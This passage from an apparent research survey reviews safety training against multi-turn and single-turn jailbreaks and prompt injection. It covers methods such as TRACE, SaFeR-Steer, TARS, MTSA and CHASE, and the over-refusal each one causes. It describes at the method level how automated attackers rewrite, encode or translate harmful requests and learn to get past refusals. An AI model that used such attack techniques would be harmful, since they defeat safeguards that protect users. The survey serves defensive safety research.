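| 0.8 | 4 | 1 | 31% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.8 | Unlimited | 1 | 20% |

With a slack of 1, the loss in transfer cancels everything the model learned. Stronger suppression can make up for slack but not for missing coverage. The bound gives no guarantee for kinds of harm missing from the training data, however firmly the model refuses the kinds it was trained on.

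The budget applies the old model's probabilities to the attacker's conversations with the new model. An attacker who adapts to the replies would have had different conversations with the old model, so halving the budget does not prove that the new model is half as risky. The budget also adds up probabilities over tokens, so it can exceed the number of turns. If it is 6 in a five-turn conversation, half of it still allows three harmful replies. Only a bound below 1 limits the attack success rate. Li and colleagues did not measure coverage, slack or leakage, so the theory explains what transfer requires but does not predict their results.

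The bound depends only on the finished model, not on the order of training. Single requests about many kinds of harm should be an easy way to raise coverage. Conversations should lower the slack, because they put training points closer to those that an attack reaches. A developer could therefore want both without having a reason to put either one first.

### Results from single requests alone

Li and colleagues then trained five models of 1 to 27 billion parameters on 400 single-turn preference pairs and no conversations. Their method, TRACE, changes how much each token counts. For every token of the safe response, it compares the reference model with an abliterated copy:

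$$r_j = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j) - \log \pi_{\text{abl}}(y_j), \qquad G_j = r_j + \lambda G_{j+1}$$

A large $r_j$ means the token is typical of a model that refuses. $G_j$ also gives the token credit for what follows it, with $\lambda$ set to 0.5. Suppose the three words in "I cannot help" have $r$ values of 1.2, 2.0 and 0.4. Their $G$ values are then 2.3, 2.2 and 0.4, so "I" counts slightly more than "cannot" because it leads to the refusal.

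TRACE selects up to ten positions in the unsafe response where the model has become most likely, relative to the reference model, to write the unsafe text. It trains against the token at each position and against likely alternatives, so that the model cannot switch to a synonym. A penalty on the size of the gradient protects general ability without any harmless training data.

Averaged over the seven multi-turn attacks and five models, the attack success rate was 29.0%. It was 52.8% for W-DOOR, an earlier method that weights each token only by its own contrast. The averages for each model, calculated from the published tables, were as follows:

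| Model | Original | Ordinary DPO | Best earlier method | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 62.3% | 59.0% | 53.1% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 58.9% | 58.9% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 56.4% | 55.0% | 49.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 59.9% | 55.6% | 42.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 47.1% | 58.3% | 54.7% | 34.4% |

Ordinary DPO on the same pairs lowered attack success by only 1 to 3 points on the three smaller models. Transfer therefore depends heavily on the loss as well as the data. On Llama, adding only the token weights to DPO lowered the average from 58.9% to 41.3%, more than half of the full improvement. A curriculum that starts with ordinary DPO on single requests may give the model little protection in conversations, even if those requests cover the right subjects.

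The results for the two largest models need checking because they probably contain copying errors. The original Qwen 3.5 27B's published scores match the original Llama's on all seven attacks, and W-DOOR's scores on Qwen 3.6 27B match its Llama scores on six of the seven. W-DOOR also ran on these two models without its token weights or its harmless data. On the three smaller models, where it ran in full, it averaged 54.1%, compared with 27.0% for TRACE.

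Li and colleagues chose TRACE's settings on Llama using the same attacks they report results on, which favors TRACE on that model. They averaged five runs of every method but used the same training seed each time, so the averages reveal little about variation between shuffles. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap of more than 20 points that also appears on Gemma and the smaller Qwen model.

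TRACE raised Llama's refusals of the harmless prompts in XSTest from 5.5% to 17.2%, but this does not account for the improvement either. With a milder setting, TRACE had a refusal rate of 12.2%, close to W-DOOR's 11.8%, but its average attack success rate was 31.3%, compared with 59.3% for W-DOOR. TRACE's strictest setting lowered attack success only to 23.6% and raised refusals to 47.5%. Li and colleagues measured over-refusal on no other model.

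Persistent attacks remain a problem. The attack from *X-Teaming* still succeeded 54% of the time on average after TRACE, and 77% of the time on Qwen 3.5 9B.

### Training on conversations

An alternative is to train on conversations directly. With supervised fine-tuning, this works much better than training on single requests. In *SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), training on conversations raised a small image-and-text model's safety score in conversations from 12.6% to 41.6%, while training on single requests raised it to 21.8%. In Li and colleagues' experiment, supervised fine-tuning on single requests did not help Llama at all.

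*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on the same conversations. Half were harmful and came from five kinds of multi-turn attack. The other half were ordinary harmless conversations of similar form and length, so that neither form nor length could reveal which conversations were harmful.

In Ma and colleagues' method, the model starts every turn by writing an assessment of what the user is trying to achieve, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply. Since safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, they use those tokens for an explicit decision instead of trying to make refusals extend further into the response. They train the model with GRPO, using one of two rewards. The first is a rule that checks the decision against the known nature of the conversation. The second comes from a judge that reads the reply, and in this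 version the model can also choose to redirect the user to something safe.

The comparison included MTSA and MUSE-D, two variants of DPO for conversations. *MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced MUSE-D. The comparison also included X-Boundary, which separates harmful from harmless conversations in the model's internal activations. The safety figures below are the average share of safe answers on five sets of attack conversations. XSB, like XSTest, measures over-refusal.

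| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: safe | Llama 3.1 8B: XSTest / XSB refused | Qwen3 8B: safe | Qwen3 8B: XSTest / XSB refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 10.0% / 30.0% | 46.1% | 7.2% / 15.6% |
| Supervised | 75.9% | 14.0% / 45.6% | 59.9% | 17.6% / 40.9% |
| DPO | 69.4% | 10.4% / 34.4% | 80.2% | 26.0% / 39.4% |
| MTSA | 69.2% | 10.8% / 36.5% | 84.8% | 38.4% / 53.5% |
| MUSE-D | 67.2% | 8.4% / 33.2% | 85.7% | 20.4% / 40.9% |
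| X-Boundary | 86.3% | 16.8% / 50.3% | 64.6% | 18.8% / 49.1% |
| Decision, rule reward | 90.4% | 20.4% / 54.4% | 93.4% | 26.4% / 56.8% |
| Decision, judge reward | 92.9% | 21.6% / 50.0% | 87.6% | 16.8% / 42.6% |

Training with an explicit decision gave the highest average safety on both models. Ma and colleagues describe over-refusal as somewhat higher, which understates the increase. With the rule reward, Qwen's refusal rate on XSB rose from 15.6% to 56.8%. At similar levels of over-refusal, the safety advantage over the best alternative is smaller. On Qwen, the judge reward gave 87.6% safe answers and MUSE-D 85.7%, with nearly the same refusal rates on both tests.

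The format also contributes. When Ma and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen the instructions for the rule version, its share of safe answers rose from 46.1% to 71.8%, about half of the total gain. The same instructions helped Llama much less, raising its share from 59.9% to 66.3%.

The attacks in these tests are scripts that do not react to the model's replies, whereas five of the seven in Li and colleagues' tests adapt. Both groups did test Llama 3.1 8B on the same collection of human-written attack conversations, which allows a rough comparison:

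| Llama 3.1 8B | TRACE, single requests only | Explicit decision with judge reward, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success before training | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Attack success after training | 22.8% | 28.9% |
| XSTest refusals before training | 5.5% | 10.0% |
| XSTest refusals after training | 17.2% | 21.6% |

The two groups used different judges and rules for counting an attack as successful, so the results in the table don't show which method is better. But training on single requests with a suitable loss improved safety about as much as training on conversations did, and increased over-refusal by about the same amount. Single-request training can therefore also make a model safer in conversations.

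### Easy and hard turns in one conversation

Some turns in a conversation are harder than others. Most turns in an attack are harmless, and the model should answer them helpfully, as usual. Ma and colleagues therefore reward only the model's response to the last turn, when the attacker finally asks for the harmful material.

Suppose prompt F takes six turns and only the last one asks for something harmful. If the reward were averaged over the turns, a model that gave in at the end would still score 0.83, because it handled the other five correctly, and a model that refused at the end would score 1. Ma and colleagues argue that the easy turns would dominate this average and teach the model to defend itself only when that is easy. When they spread the reward over all the turns, safety fell, but over-refusal also fell, to the lowest level in that set of tests. Rewarding only the last turn therefore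 seems to make the model more inclined to refuse in general, as well as better at recognizing the attack.

Easy turns also caused a problem when Ma and colleagues limited only the total length of a conversation. The model learned to write long answers to the early turns, which used up the limit and left the difficult last answer cut short or missing. Setting a separate limit for each turn solved the problem.

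A reward on the last turn suits attacks that save the harmful request for the end. It works less well when the attacker collects the harmful material piece by piece, because the model gets no direct signal about what it gave away in earlier turns.

Yan and colleagues train on some of the middle turns as well. They use a tree search to explore many ways an attack could continue from each turn. If 12 of 20 continuations end in a harmful answer, for example, the risk at that turn is 0.6. When the risk exceeds a threshold, the method pairs the model's reply at that turn with a safer version that the model writes itself. The pair goes into the DPO data even if the original reply was not harmful.

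On Qwen 2.5 7B, this reduced the success rates of three multi-turn attacks to 16.5%, 14.5% and 47.5%, compared with 20.0%, 38.5% and 54.5% after ordinary DPO. The training conversations came from attacks on a different model, Llama 3 8B, so the benefit carried over between models. The advantage over ordinary DPO was less consistent in Ma and colleagues' comparison. MUSE-D's share of safe answers was 5.5 points higher than DPO's on Qwen3 and 2.2 points lower on Llama.

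A third approach measures the difficulty of each turn during training. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, train image-and-text models with a method they call TAD-Align. It samples eight rollouts and scores the safety of each turn in every rollout. The uncertainty of turn $t$, and the weight it gets in the reward, are

$$U_t = \text{Var}_t \cdot e^{-\bar{r}_t}, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{U_t}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}$$

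where $\bar{r}_t$ is the average safety score and $\text{Var}_t$ the variance between rollouts. A turn gets extra weight if the model sometimes handles it safely and sometimes does not.

The size of this effect depends on the scale of the scores. If they run from 0 to 1 and half the rollouts fail at the last of four turns, $U_t$ is about 0.15 for that turn and 0 for the others. The last turn then gets a weight of 0.28 and the others get 0.24 each, so the turns are weighted almost equally. A turn at which the model is consistently unsafe gets no more weight than one it always handles safely, because the variance is 0 in both cases and so $U_t$ is too, although Zhu and colleagues say that the exponential term handles consistently unsafe turns.

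These three methods treat different turns as important, but all aim to keep easy turns from dominating training. The number of turns is therefore a doubtful measure of difficulty, since a three-turn conversation may contain more hard decisions than a ten-turn one. A curriculum could instead rank conversations by their hardest turn, using either the tree search's risk estimate or the variance between rollouts.

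### From conversations back to single requests

Developers would have less need for a separate stage of training on single requests if training on conversations also protected models against single-turn attacks. Yan and colleagues tested their conversation-trained models on four single-turn attacks, which rewrite the request persuasively, encode it in a cipher, turn it into a programming task or translate it into another language. The table shows attack success rates before and after training.

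| Form of the request | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive rewriting | 9.5% → 0% | 22.0% → 0% | 19.0% → 2.0% |
| Cipher | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 68.5% → 43.0% |
| Programming task | 27.5% → 26.0% | 59.0% → 48.5% | 35.5% → 31.5% |
| Another language | 80.0% → 42.5% | 63.5% → 41.0% | 75.0% → 75.5% |

The training nearly stopped the persuasive attack from working. Like the training conversations, that attack uses ordinary language. The training worked less reliably against the other attacks. Translated requests succeeded about half as often as before on the smaller Llama model but just as often on Qwen. The change from 27.5% to 26.0% on programming tasks is too small to distinguish from chance if the test used 200 requests, as seems likely from the percentages.

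This pattern fits Li and colleagues' theory if a cipher or a programming task increases the slack. The intent is the same, but the text differs so much from the training data that less of the suppression carries over. But Yan and colleagues did not measure slack, and a model's familiarity with each language or cipher could produce similar differences.

*X-Teaming* found little transfer from multi-turn training to single-turn safety. Llama 3.1 8B, trained with 14,000 attack conversations, gave harmful answers to 23.7% of single-turn adversarial prompts, compared with 25.8% for the baseline. With a different set of conversations, the rate was 27.3%. Conversations are therefore not a dependable replacement for single-turn safety data, at least for requests in unusual forms.

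### Learning to decline first

TAD-Align comes closest to this curriculum. Before reinforcement learning on conversations, Zhu and colleagues fine-tune the model on about 500 single-turn examples. Of these, 300 are refusals of harmful requests, and 200 are health and finance questions for which the model recommends a professional.

They added this first phase after reinforcement learning alone brought only modest improvements. In the attacks that still succeeded, the model often recognized the harmful intent and answered anyway. Zhu and colleagues concluded that a model should learn to decline harmful requests before it learns to give useful answers in conversations. With both phases, the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-VL 7B on an eight-turn benchmark fell from 48.9% to 28.1%.

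Using both phases generally worked better than using either alone. The exception was Qwen, which was slightly less safe on one jailbreak benchmark after reinforcement learning than after the refusal phase. This could be mild forgetting, since the reinforcement learning phase does not include the refusal examples.

These results support including the refusal phase but provide little evidence about where to place it. Zhu and colleagues removed the first phase in one comparison and the second in another, but never reversed them or mixed the refusals into the later training. The first phase also adds data and uses a different training method, so removing it changes more than the order.

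Starting with refusals helps with the problem described earlier, that GRPO learns nothing when every rollout is unsafe. Refusals taken from conversations could serve the same purpose, so this benefit supports doing supervised training before reinforcement learning but does not require single requests to come before conversations.

Forgetting is a better reason to put conversations last. A final stage of short refusals could make the model refuse too early in a discussion, whereas conversations show both when to help and when to stop. The final stage would still have to include some plain requests.

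No published study appears to have held the data fixed and varied only whether single-turn or multi-turn examples come first. Such a study could follow the design proposed earlier for harmful prompts and look-alikes, with the same loss throughout. It would also have to measure training in tokens or model replies as well as examples, because one long conversation can contain as much text as dozens of single requests. The tests should include adaptive attacks and harmless conversations that resemble them.

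## Reinforcement learning against attacks that grow harder

GRPO learns little from a prompt when its rollouts are all safe or all unsafe. As a model improves, more of its training prompts produce only safe rollouts, so it learns less and less from a fixed set of prompts. To counter this, developers can choose prompts of suitable difficulty or train the model against an attacker that keeps looking for new weaknesses.

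### How often a prompt gives no signal

For each prompt, GRPO samples $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ and gives each answer an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero.

Suppose a safe answer earns 1 and an unsafe one 0, and each answer is safe with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $G$ answers are safe with probability $p^G$ and all are unsafe with probability $(1-p)^G$, so

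$$P(\text{no signal}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

In a group of eight responses, the probability that all are safe or all are unsafe is $0.98^8 + 0.02^8 \approx 0.85$ when the model is safe 98% of the time, and $2 \times 0.5^8 \approx 0.008$ when it is safe 50% of the time.

| Chance of a safe answer | No signal, groups of 8 | No signal, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | below 0.1% |
| 80% | 17% | below 0.1% |
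| 90% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 66% | 4% |
| 98% | 85% | 27% |
| 99% | 92% | 53% |

The formula is symmetric, so a prompt that the model handles safely 2% of the time is as uninformative as one it handles safely 98% of the time. In a batch of 32 prompts that are each handled safely 98% of the time, only about five affect the model. Larger groups help, but generating eight times as many answers takes eight times as much compute.

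The probabilities apply to individual prompts, not to dataset averages. When Gupta and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of 5,000 disguised requests, more than half of the requests produced no harmful answers. GRPO would use most of its computation on such prompts, and the model would learn almost nothing about safety from them.

A graded reward breaks the ties but may not solve the problem. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, rewards of 0.90 and 0.91 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1. If all eight answers are refusals, the model learns which refusals the judge scores highest.

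### TARS: a mixture that keeps refusal from being enough

A reward that saturates can also damage the model. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to reason before answering. On harmful prompts, an answer earned the full reward if a moderation tool gave it a harm score below 0.1. A refusal, an irrelevant remark and an empty reply could all score that low.

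When they trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward quickly reached its ceiling and the responses became much shorter. The model stopped reasoning and refused harmless prompts as well. Their final method, TARS, has three parts:

1. Light supervised training teaches the model to write out its reasoning. It uses 1,000 harmful prompts and about 3,600 sample responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, for three passes at a low learning rate.
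2. The prompts for reinforcement learning combine harmful requests with ordinary harmless ones and harmless look-alikes, which Kim and colleagues call ambiguous prompts. There are 2,000 in total. Some of the harmful ones come from an automated search for weaknesses in the model after the first stage.
3. GRPO then trains the model with eight rollouts per prompt. Harmful prompts keep the safety reward, while harmless prompts use a separate reward for completing the task.

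Safe answers to harmful prompts remain tied, but the harmless prompts add other groups in which the answers differ in quality and a refusal scores badly, so training still rewards the model for thinking about what the user wants.

Kim and colleagues varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%. More harmful prompts made the model safer but increased refusals and shortened its reasoning. Adding the look-alikes reduced over-refusal at about the same level of safety when harmful prompts made up half or more of the data. Also applying the task-completion reward to harmful prompts gave a similar trade-off over a narrower range.

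The supervised stage also had to be light. Doubling the number of passes over the data and roughly tripling the learning rate worsened the trade-off after reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues attribute this to less varied answers, which fits the formula above, since GRPO needs answers that differ.

They also compared TARS with further supervised training on the same prompts, using eight DeepSeek-R1 responses per prompt to match the number of rollouts. With half the prompts harmful, and counting only responses in which the model finished its reasoning properly, the attack success rates were as follows:

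| Attack | Supervised training | TARS |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (adds an optimized string) | 17.3% | 7.2% |
| PAIR (rewrites the request) | 27.0% | 5.6% |

TARS has no attacker that improves during training, and its prompts do not get harder on a schedule. Learning from scored samples of the model's own behavior can therefore help a great deal without a curriculum.

### SaFeR-Steer: from fixed conversations to a tutor that reacts

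An attacker that responds to the model can produce difficult prompts automatically. Hu and colleagues built such a system for conversations about images. Their method, SaFeR-Steer, has three stages:

1. A language model expands single requests into scripts for the user's side of a conversation. Some scripts are harmless, some hide a risk and some are strong attacks. The method keeps a strong attack only if it succeeds against a fixed model.
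2. One model plays the user, adapting each scripted message to the conversation so far, and a stronger model writes the replies. Only conversations in which every reply is safe, and the replies are helpful on average, enter the supervised training set of 12,934 conversations.
3. The trained model then talks to a "tutor", another language model. After each reply, the tutor scores it for safety, usefulness and faithfulness and rewrites the next scripted message to exploit what the model has just said. GRPO trains on 2,000 such scripts, with five rollouts each.

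The reward for a whole conversation combines its worst and average turn:

$$R = \lambda \min_t r_t + (1-\lambda)\,\bar{r}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, a conversation with nine perfect replies and one that scores 0 receives 0.45, whereas the average alone would be 0.9. This is another way to keep high scores on easy turns from obscuring a failure.

The table shows the average share of responses or conversations that met the safety standard on five benchmarks.

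| Training | 3B: single requests | 3B: conversations | 7B: single requests | 7B: conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 12.6% | 56.2% | 24.7% |
| Supervised stage | 79.9% | 41.6% | 83.6% | 50.3% |
| Supervised stage, then tutor | 81.8% | 55.6% | 87.9% | 64.9% |

The tutor stage improved safety by 2 to 4 points on single requests and by about 14 points on conversations. Helpfulness also rose, for example from 66.9% to 72.4% in the larger model's conversations, so the model did not become safer simply by refusing more.

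Hu and colleagues also removed parts of the method from the 3-billion-parameter version. These are its safety scores in conversations:

| Version | Safe |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without the supervised stage | 24.5% |
| Supervised stage only | 41.6% |
| Both stages, but the tutor does not adapt its messages | 51.1% |
| Both stages, without the combined worst-and-average reward | 51.1% |
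| Full method | 55.6% |

Reinforcement learning with fixed user messages accounts for 9.5 of the 14 points that the last stage added. Adapting the messages added the other 4.5, about a third of the gain. That third is not clearly due to rising difficulty, because Hu and colleagues do not train the tutor, so it reacts within a conversation but does not become a better attacker over the run. Adapted messages may also help because they follow naturally from the model's reply, which fixed messages do not always do.

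The supervised stage mattered most, and reinforcement learning worked poorly without it. More training alone was not enough. When both stages used single requests, reinforcement learning lowered the conversation score from 21.8% to 17.1%.

On SafeMT, an independent benchmark, the full method lowered the attack success rate at every conversation length, but by less in longer conversations. The rate fell by 76% in two-turn conversations (from 25.6% to 6.2%) and by 38% in eight-turn ones (from 33.5% to 20.8%).

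### Attackers that train as well

In a true automatic curriculum, the attacker also learns. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, give a theoretical argument for training both sides. The reward $r$ is negative for an unsafe response, and the attacker tries to minimize what the defender tries to maximize:

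$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(y_A, y_D)\right]$$

Suppose training reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy. The defender can earn 0 by refusing every prompt, so its average reward must be at least 0. If any prompt led to a lower reward, the attacker would switch to it. The defender must therefore respond safely to every prompt, at least according to the reward model. Real training may never reach an equilibrium, and a model that refuses everything also satisfies this guarantee.

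The argument does not show that the attacks will stay at a useful level of difficulty. The attacker aims to succeed every time, and if it did, GRPO would have as little to learn from as if every attack failed. Keeping the attacks at a useful level depends on the attacker and defender improving at similar rates.

*MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains an attacker model and a target model in alternation over three rounds. In each round, the attacker pursues 600 harmful goals in conversations of up to five turns with the target, and both models then train on preference data from those conversations. The method rewards the attacker for unsafe answers and varied attacks, and the target for safety and helpfulness. To score a reply in the middle of a conversation, it continues the conversation to its end and uses the final reward, so the target can learn from early mistakes.

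*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) starts with an attacker that has seen no examples of jailbreaks and uses GRPO to train it to rewrite harmful requests. The reward is the product of two scores, one for how far the rewrite gets past the target's refusals and one for how well the answer serves the original request. The attacker therefore gains little by making the request harmless, because scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a reward of 0.09, whereas an average would give 0.5.

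The CHASE defender, Llama 3.1 8B, first trained with GRPO on about 800 plain harmful requests and 800 rewrites that had worked on the original model. After this stage it refused 48% of the rewrites. Markasserithodi and colleagues then sampled more answers and used the best refusals for supervised training, together with plain refusals and harmless examples. This made the model more reliably refuse requests it had refused only occasionally.

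They say that most prompts gave GRPO almost no signal because the model nearly always refused the plain requests and nearly always complied with the rewrites. This is convincing for the rewrites, where complying always scores 0. But refusals of plain requests scored between 0.55 and 1 depending on quality, and dividing by the standard deviation would turn those differences into full-sized advantages. Much of the training on plain requests may therefore have changed the style of refusals.

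The table shows how the defenders improved. For MTSA, the target is Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and the outside figure is the average for two multi-turn attacks not used in training. The CHASE column gives the average harmfulness of answers under five outside attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rounds completed | MTSA: success of its final attacker | MTSA: success of outside attacks | CHASE: harmfulness |
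|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.5% | 50.5% | 0.479 |
| 1 | 42.5% | 27.8% | 0.272 |
| 2 | 30.5% | 20.8% | 0.162 |
| 3 | 23.5% | 16.0% | 0.115 |

Between 57% and 66% of each total improvement came in the first round, before either attacker had trained against an improved defender. Most of the benefit therefore cannot have come from attacks that grew harder in response to the defense. The later rounds did help, but they also added fresh attacks and more training, so harder attacks may not explain their gains.

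The attackers' own results are mixed. In MTSA, the attacker's average success rate on six models rose slightly, from 58.1% after one round to 63.9% after three. In CHASE, the share of rewrites that got an answer rose from 51% to 76%, but the average harmfulness score of the attacks fell from 0.47 to 0.22, meaning the answers were less useful to someone with harmful intent.

Guo and colleagues compared MTSA with MART, an earlier method that also trains both the attacker and the target but uses single-turn attacks. After three rounds, MTSA's final attacker succeeded 48.5% of the time against the MART-trained Zephyr, about twice as often as against MTSA's target. The comparison favors MTSA because its target had trained against earlier versions of the same attacker. The two methods also differ in their loss and the length of their attacks, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of rising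 difficulty.

The two methods had very different reported side effects. In MTSA, Zephyr's refusals on XSTest fell from 28.3% to 23.1%, although Guo and colleagues describe a 5.62% increase in over-refusal in a separate analysis. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the CHASE defender refused 55.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts after one round, compared with 7.6% for the untrained model. It refused 92% of harmless questions set in games or fiction. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

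Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that this over-refusal is partly a strength, since many jailbreaks use fiction. But it also means the fictional setting has become a cue for refusal, much like the harmless phrases in plain harmful prompts. The defender refused none of 100 ordinary harmless prompts, but these came from the same collection as its harmless training examples.

### Rising difficulty or fresh attacks?

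Adaptive training gives the model new prompts, often more of them, that target its current weaknesses. It also uses more computation. Several experiments separate the effects of some of these changes.

Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts with self-play, in which one model alternates between attacking and defending. The attacker rewrites harmless requests as well as harmful ones and also wins if the defender refuses a harmless request. The defender therefore faces look-alikes that change along with the attacks. These are the results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model:

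| Training | Disguised requests: attack success | HarmBench attacks: success | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 13.1% | 0.8% |
| Fixed prompts | 51.4% | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| Fixed prompts, plus general examples | 50.5% | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| Self-play, plus general examples | 37.2% | 6.4% | 3.1% |

Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed prompts. But with the general examples added, both methods took about three and a half hours on an 8-billion-parameter model, and self-play still did better on most safety tests, so extra computing time is unlikely to explain its advantage. The kind of prompt may explain part of it, because self-play turns plain requests into disguised ones.

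As a control for the source of the attacks, Markasserithodi and colleagues also ran CHASE's defender training on attacks from PAIR instead of their own attacker. Average harmfulness fell by 28.6% with PAIR's attacks, compared with 43.2% in the original training. The PAIR-trained defender was much better than the original against PAIR but weaker against most other methods. The choice of attacks can therefore matter even when the pipeline and schedule are the same.

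The closest test of an improving attacker comes from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained OpenAI models to keep following a developer's instructions when another message tries to override them. They compared three attackers:

- a fixed model that writes attacks
- the same kind of fixed model, which can test its attacks on the defender and revise them
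- an attacker that trains at the same time as the defender

All three can generate new attacks, and the second can also adapt each one to the current defender. The third gave the fastest improvement and the most robust defender. Simple attempts to override instructions appeared early in training, and more elaborate deceptions appeared later. The attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to resist one strategy, then rose again when the attacker found another.

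This is good evidence that a learning attacker provides better training data than a fixed one. But a learning attacker soon produces stronger attacks, and a defender might benefit just as much from strong attacks in any order. A cleaner test would save every attack from a self-play run and train two new copies of the defender on them, one in the original order and one in shuffled order. If both did equally well, the benefit would come from the collection of attacks and not from their rising difficulty. None of these studies ran this comparison.

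Wallace and colleagues also provide evidence that training on easier attacks can help a model resist harder ones. They ranked a set of attacks by how often each succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and held out the stronger half for testing. The share of attacks that the model resisted rose above 50% on these and other kinds of held-out attack, and reached 89% in the best case. They did not train a model on the stronger half, so the result does not show which half is better for training.

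### Attackers that repeat themselves

An attacker that finds one reliable strategy gains little from looking for another. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks ended up using the same tactic, even though the starting requests were varied. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, because the defender learned to resist whatever the attacker used most.

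Self-play does not always prevent this. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker facing a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, even when both were learning. They used many defenders with different strengths so that no one attack would work on all of them. In a test with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's weaknesses.

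MTSA rewards variety directly, and Guo and colleagues also chose varied examples for the attacker's first training. They generated 400 examples and found that the 100 least similar to one another gave the best balance of variety and effectiveness after a round of training. They acknowledge that the attacks still depend on hand-written templates, which limits how far the attacker can move beyond them.

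A narrow attacker can also make the model look safer than it is, since the defender's training score can rise just because the attacker has stopped finding new strategies. Tests with outside attacks, such as those used for MTSA and CHASE, are therefore more informative than the training score.

### Defenders that forget

A defender can also lose its resistance to old attacks once the attacker stops using them. Cai, Liu and Song addressed the same problem in image classifiers by mixing weaker attacks back into later batches. CHASE may show a mild case. On one of its two test sets, the original Llama refused 92% of harmful requests translated into less common languages, while the trained defender refused 77%. On the other set, the refusal rate rose from 54% to 69%.

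Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, address forgetting with a pool of past failures. Their method, Safety Self-Play, uses one model as attacker and defender. When the defender handles an attack badly, the attack goes into the pool, and later batches include some of these stored attacks. The method chooses the attacks with the highest scores:

$$\text{score}_i = (1 - \bar{r}_i) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i + 1}}$$

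Here $\bar{r}_i$ is the defender's latest reward on attack $i$, $N$ is the number of attacks in the pool, $n_i$ is how often the method has reused attack $i$, and $c$ weights the second term. The first term favors attacks that still succeed, and the second favors those the model has rarely practised on. With $N = 1{,}000$ and $c = 0.1$, the second term is 0.26 for an attack that the method has never reused and 0.08 after nine uses.

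On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, the average success rate of six attacks fell from 77.7% to 2.0%, compared with 3.5% for the best competing method. However, all the training goals are harmful and a refusal earns the maximum reward, so the reward doesn't discourage over-refusal.

The pool also gives less protection against forgetting than its purpose suggests. Once the defender's reward on an attack passes a threshold, the method removes that attack from the pool. This keeps training focused on unsolved attacks, but if the model later loses its defense against a removed attack, the loss will go unnoticed unless the attacker happens to try the same thing again. Keeping a random sample of solved attacks in every batch would help detect such losses. By the calculation at the start of this section, 85% of the GRPO groups for an attack that the model resists 98% of the time would have no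 effect on training, so the main drawback of keeping it would be the extra computation. If the model began to forget the defense, more groups would contain unsafe answers and the attack would affect training more.

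## The order of whole training phases

Unlike sorting examples by difficulty, swapping two phases of training does not require scoring each example. A few experiments have made such a swap, and others have moved safety data earlier or later in training. In some of these experiments the model's behavior depends mostly on the last phase, while in others an early phase has effects that persist through all later training.

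### Safety refusals and "I don't know"

A model can decline a request because it does not know the answer or because answering would be unsafe. For example, it should say that it does not know the phone number of a person who does not exist, and it should refuse to give out a real person's private number. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) taught both kinds of refusal to three chat models in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

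They used an existing method for each phase. The knowledge phase trains the model to decline questions it cannot answer reliably. The safety phase trains it to refuse unsafe requests and to answer harmless requests that resemble them. They ran the two phases in both orders, and also trained each model in a single run on the two datasets shuffled together. Every run updated all the weights and made three passes over its data. The table averages the published results over the three models.

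| | Original | Knowledge, then safety | Safety, then knowledge | Shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.7% | 67.3% | 56.1% | 60.7% |
| School mathematics | 58.6% | 62.8% | 47.0% | 53.4% |
| Trivia answered correctly | 58.9% | 56.6% | 42.3% | 40.3% |
| Trivia answered wrongly | 23.2% | 10.8% | 11.7% | 16.4% |
| Harmful requests refused (AdvBench) | 30.3% | 68.8% | 93.9% | 65.7% |
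| Harmless look-alikes refused (XSTest) | 48.2% | 21.9% | 74.9% | 24.7% |

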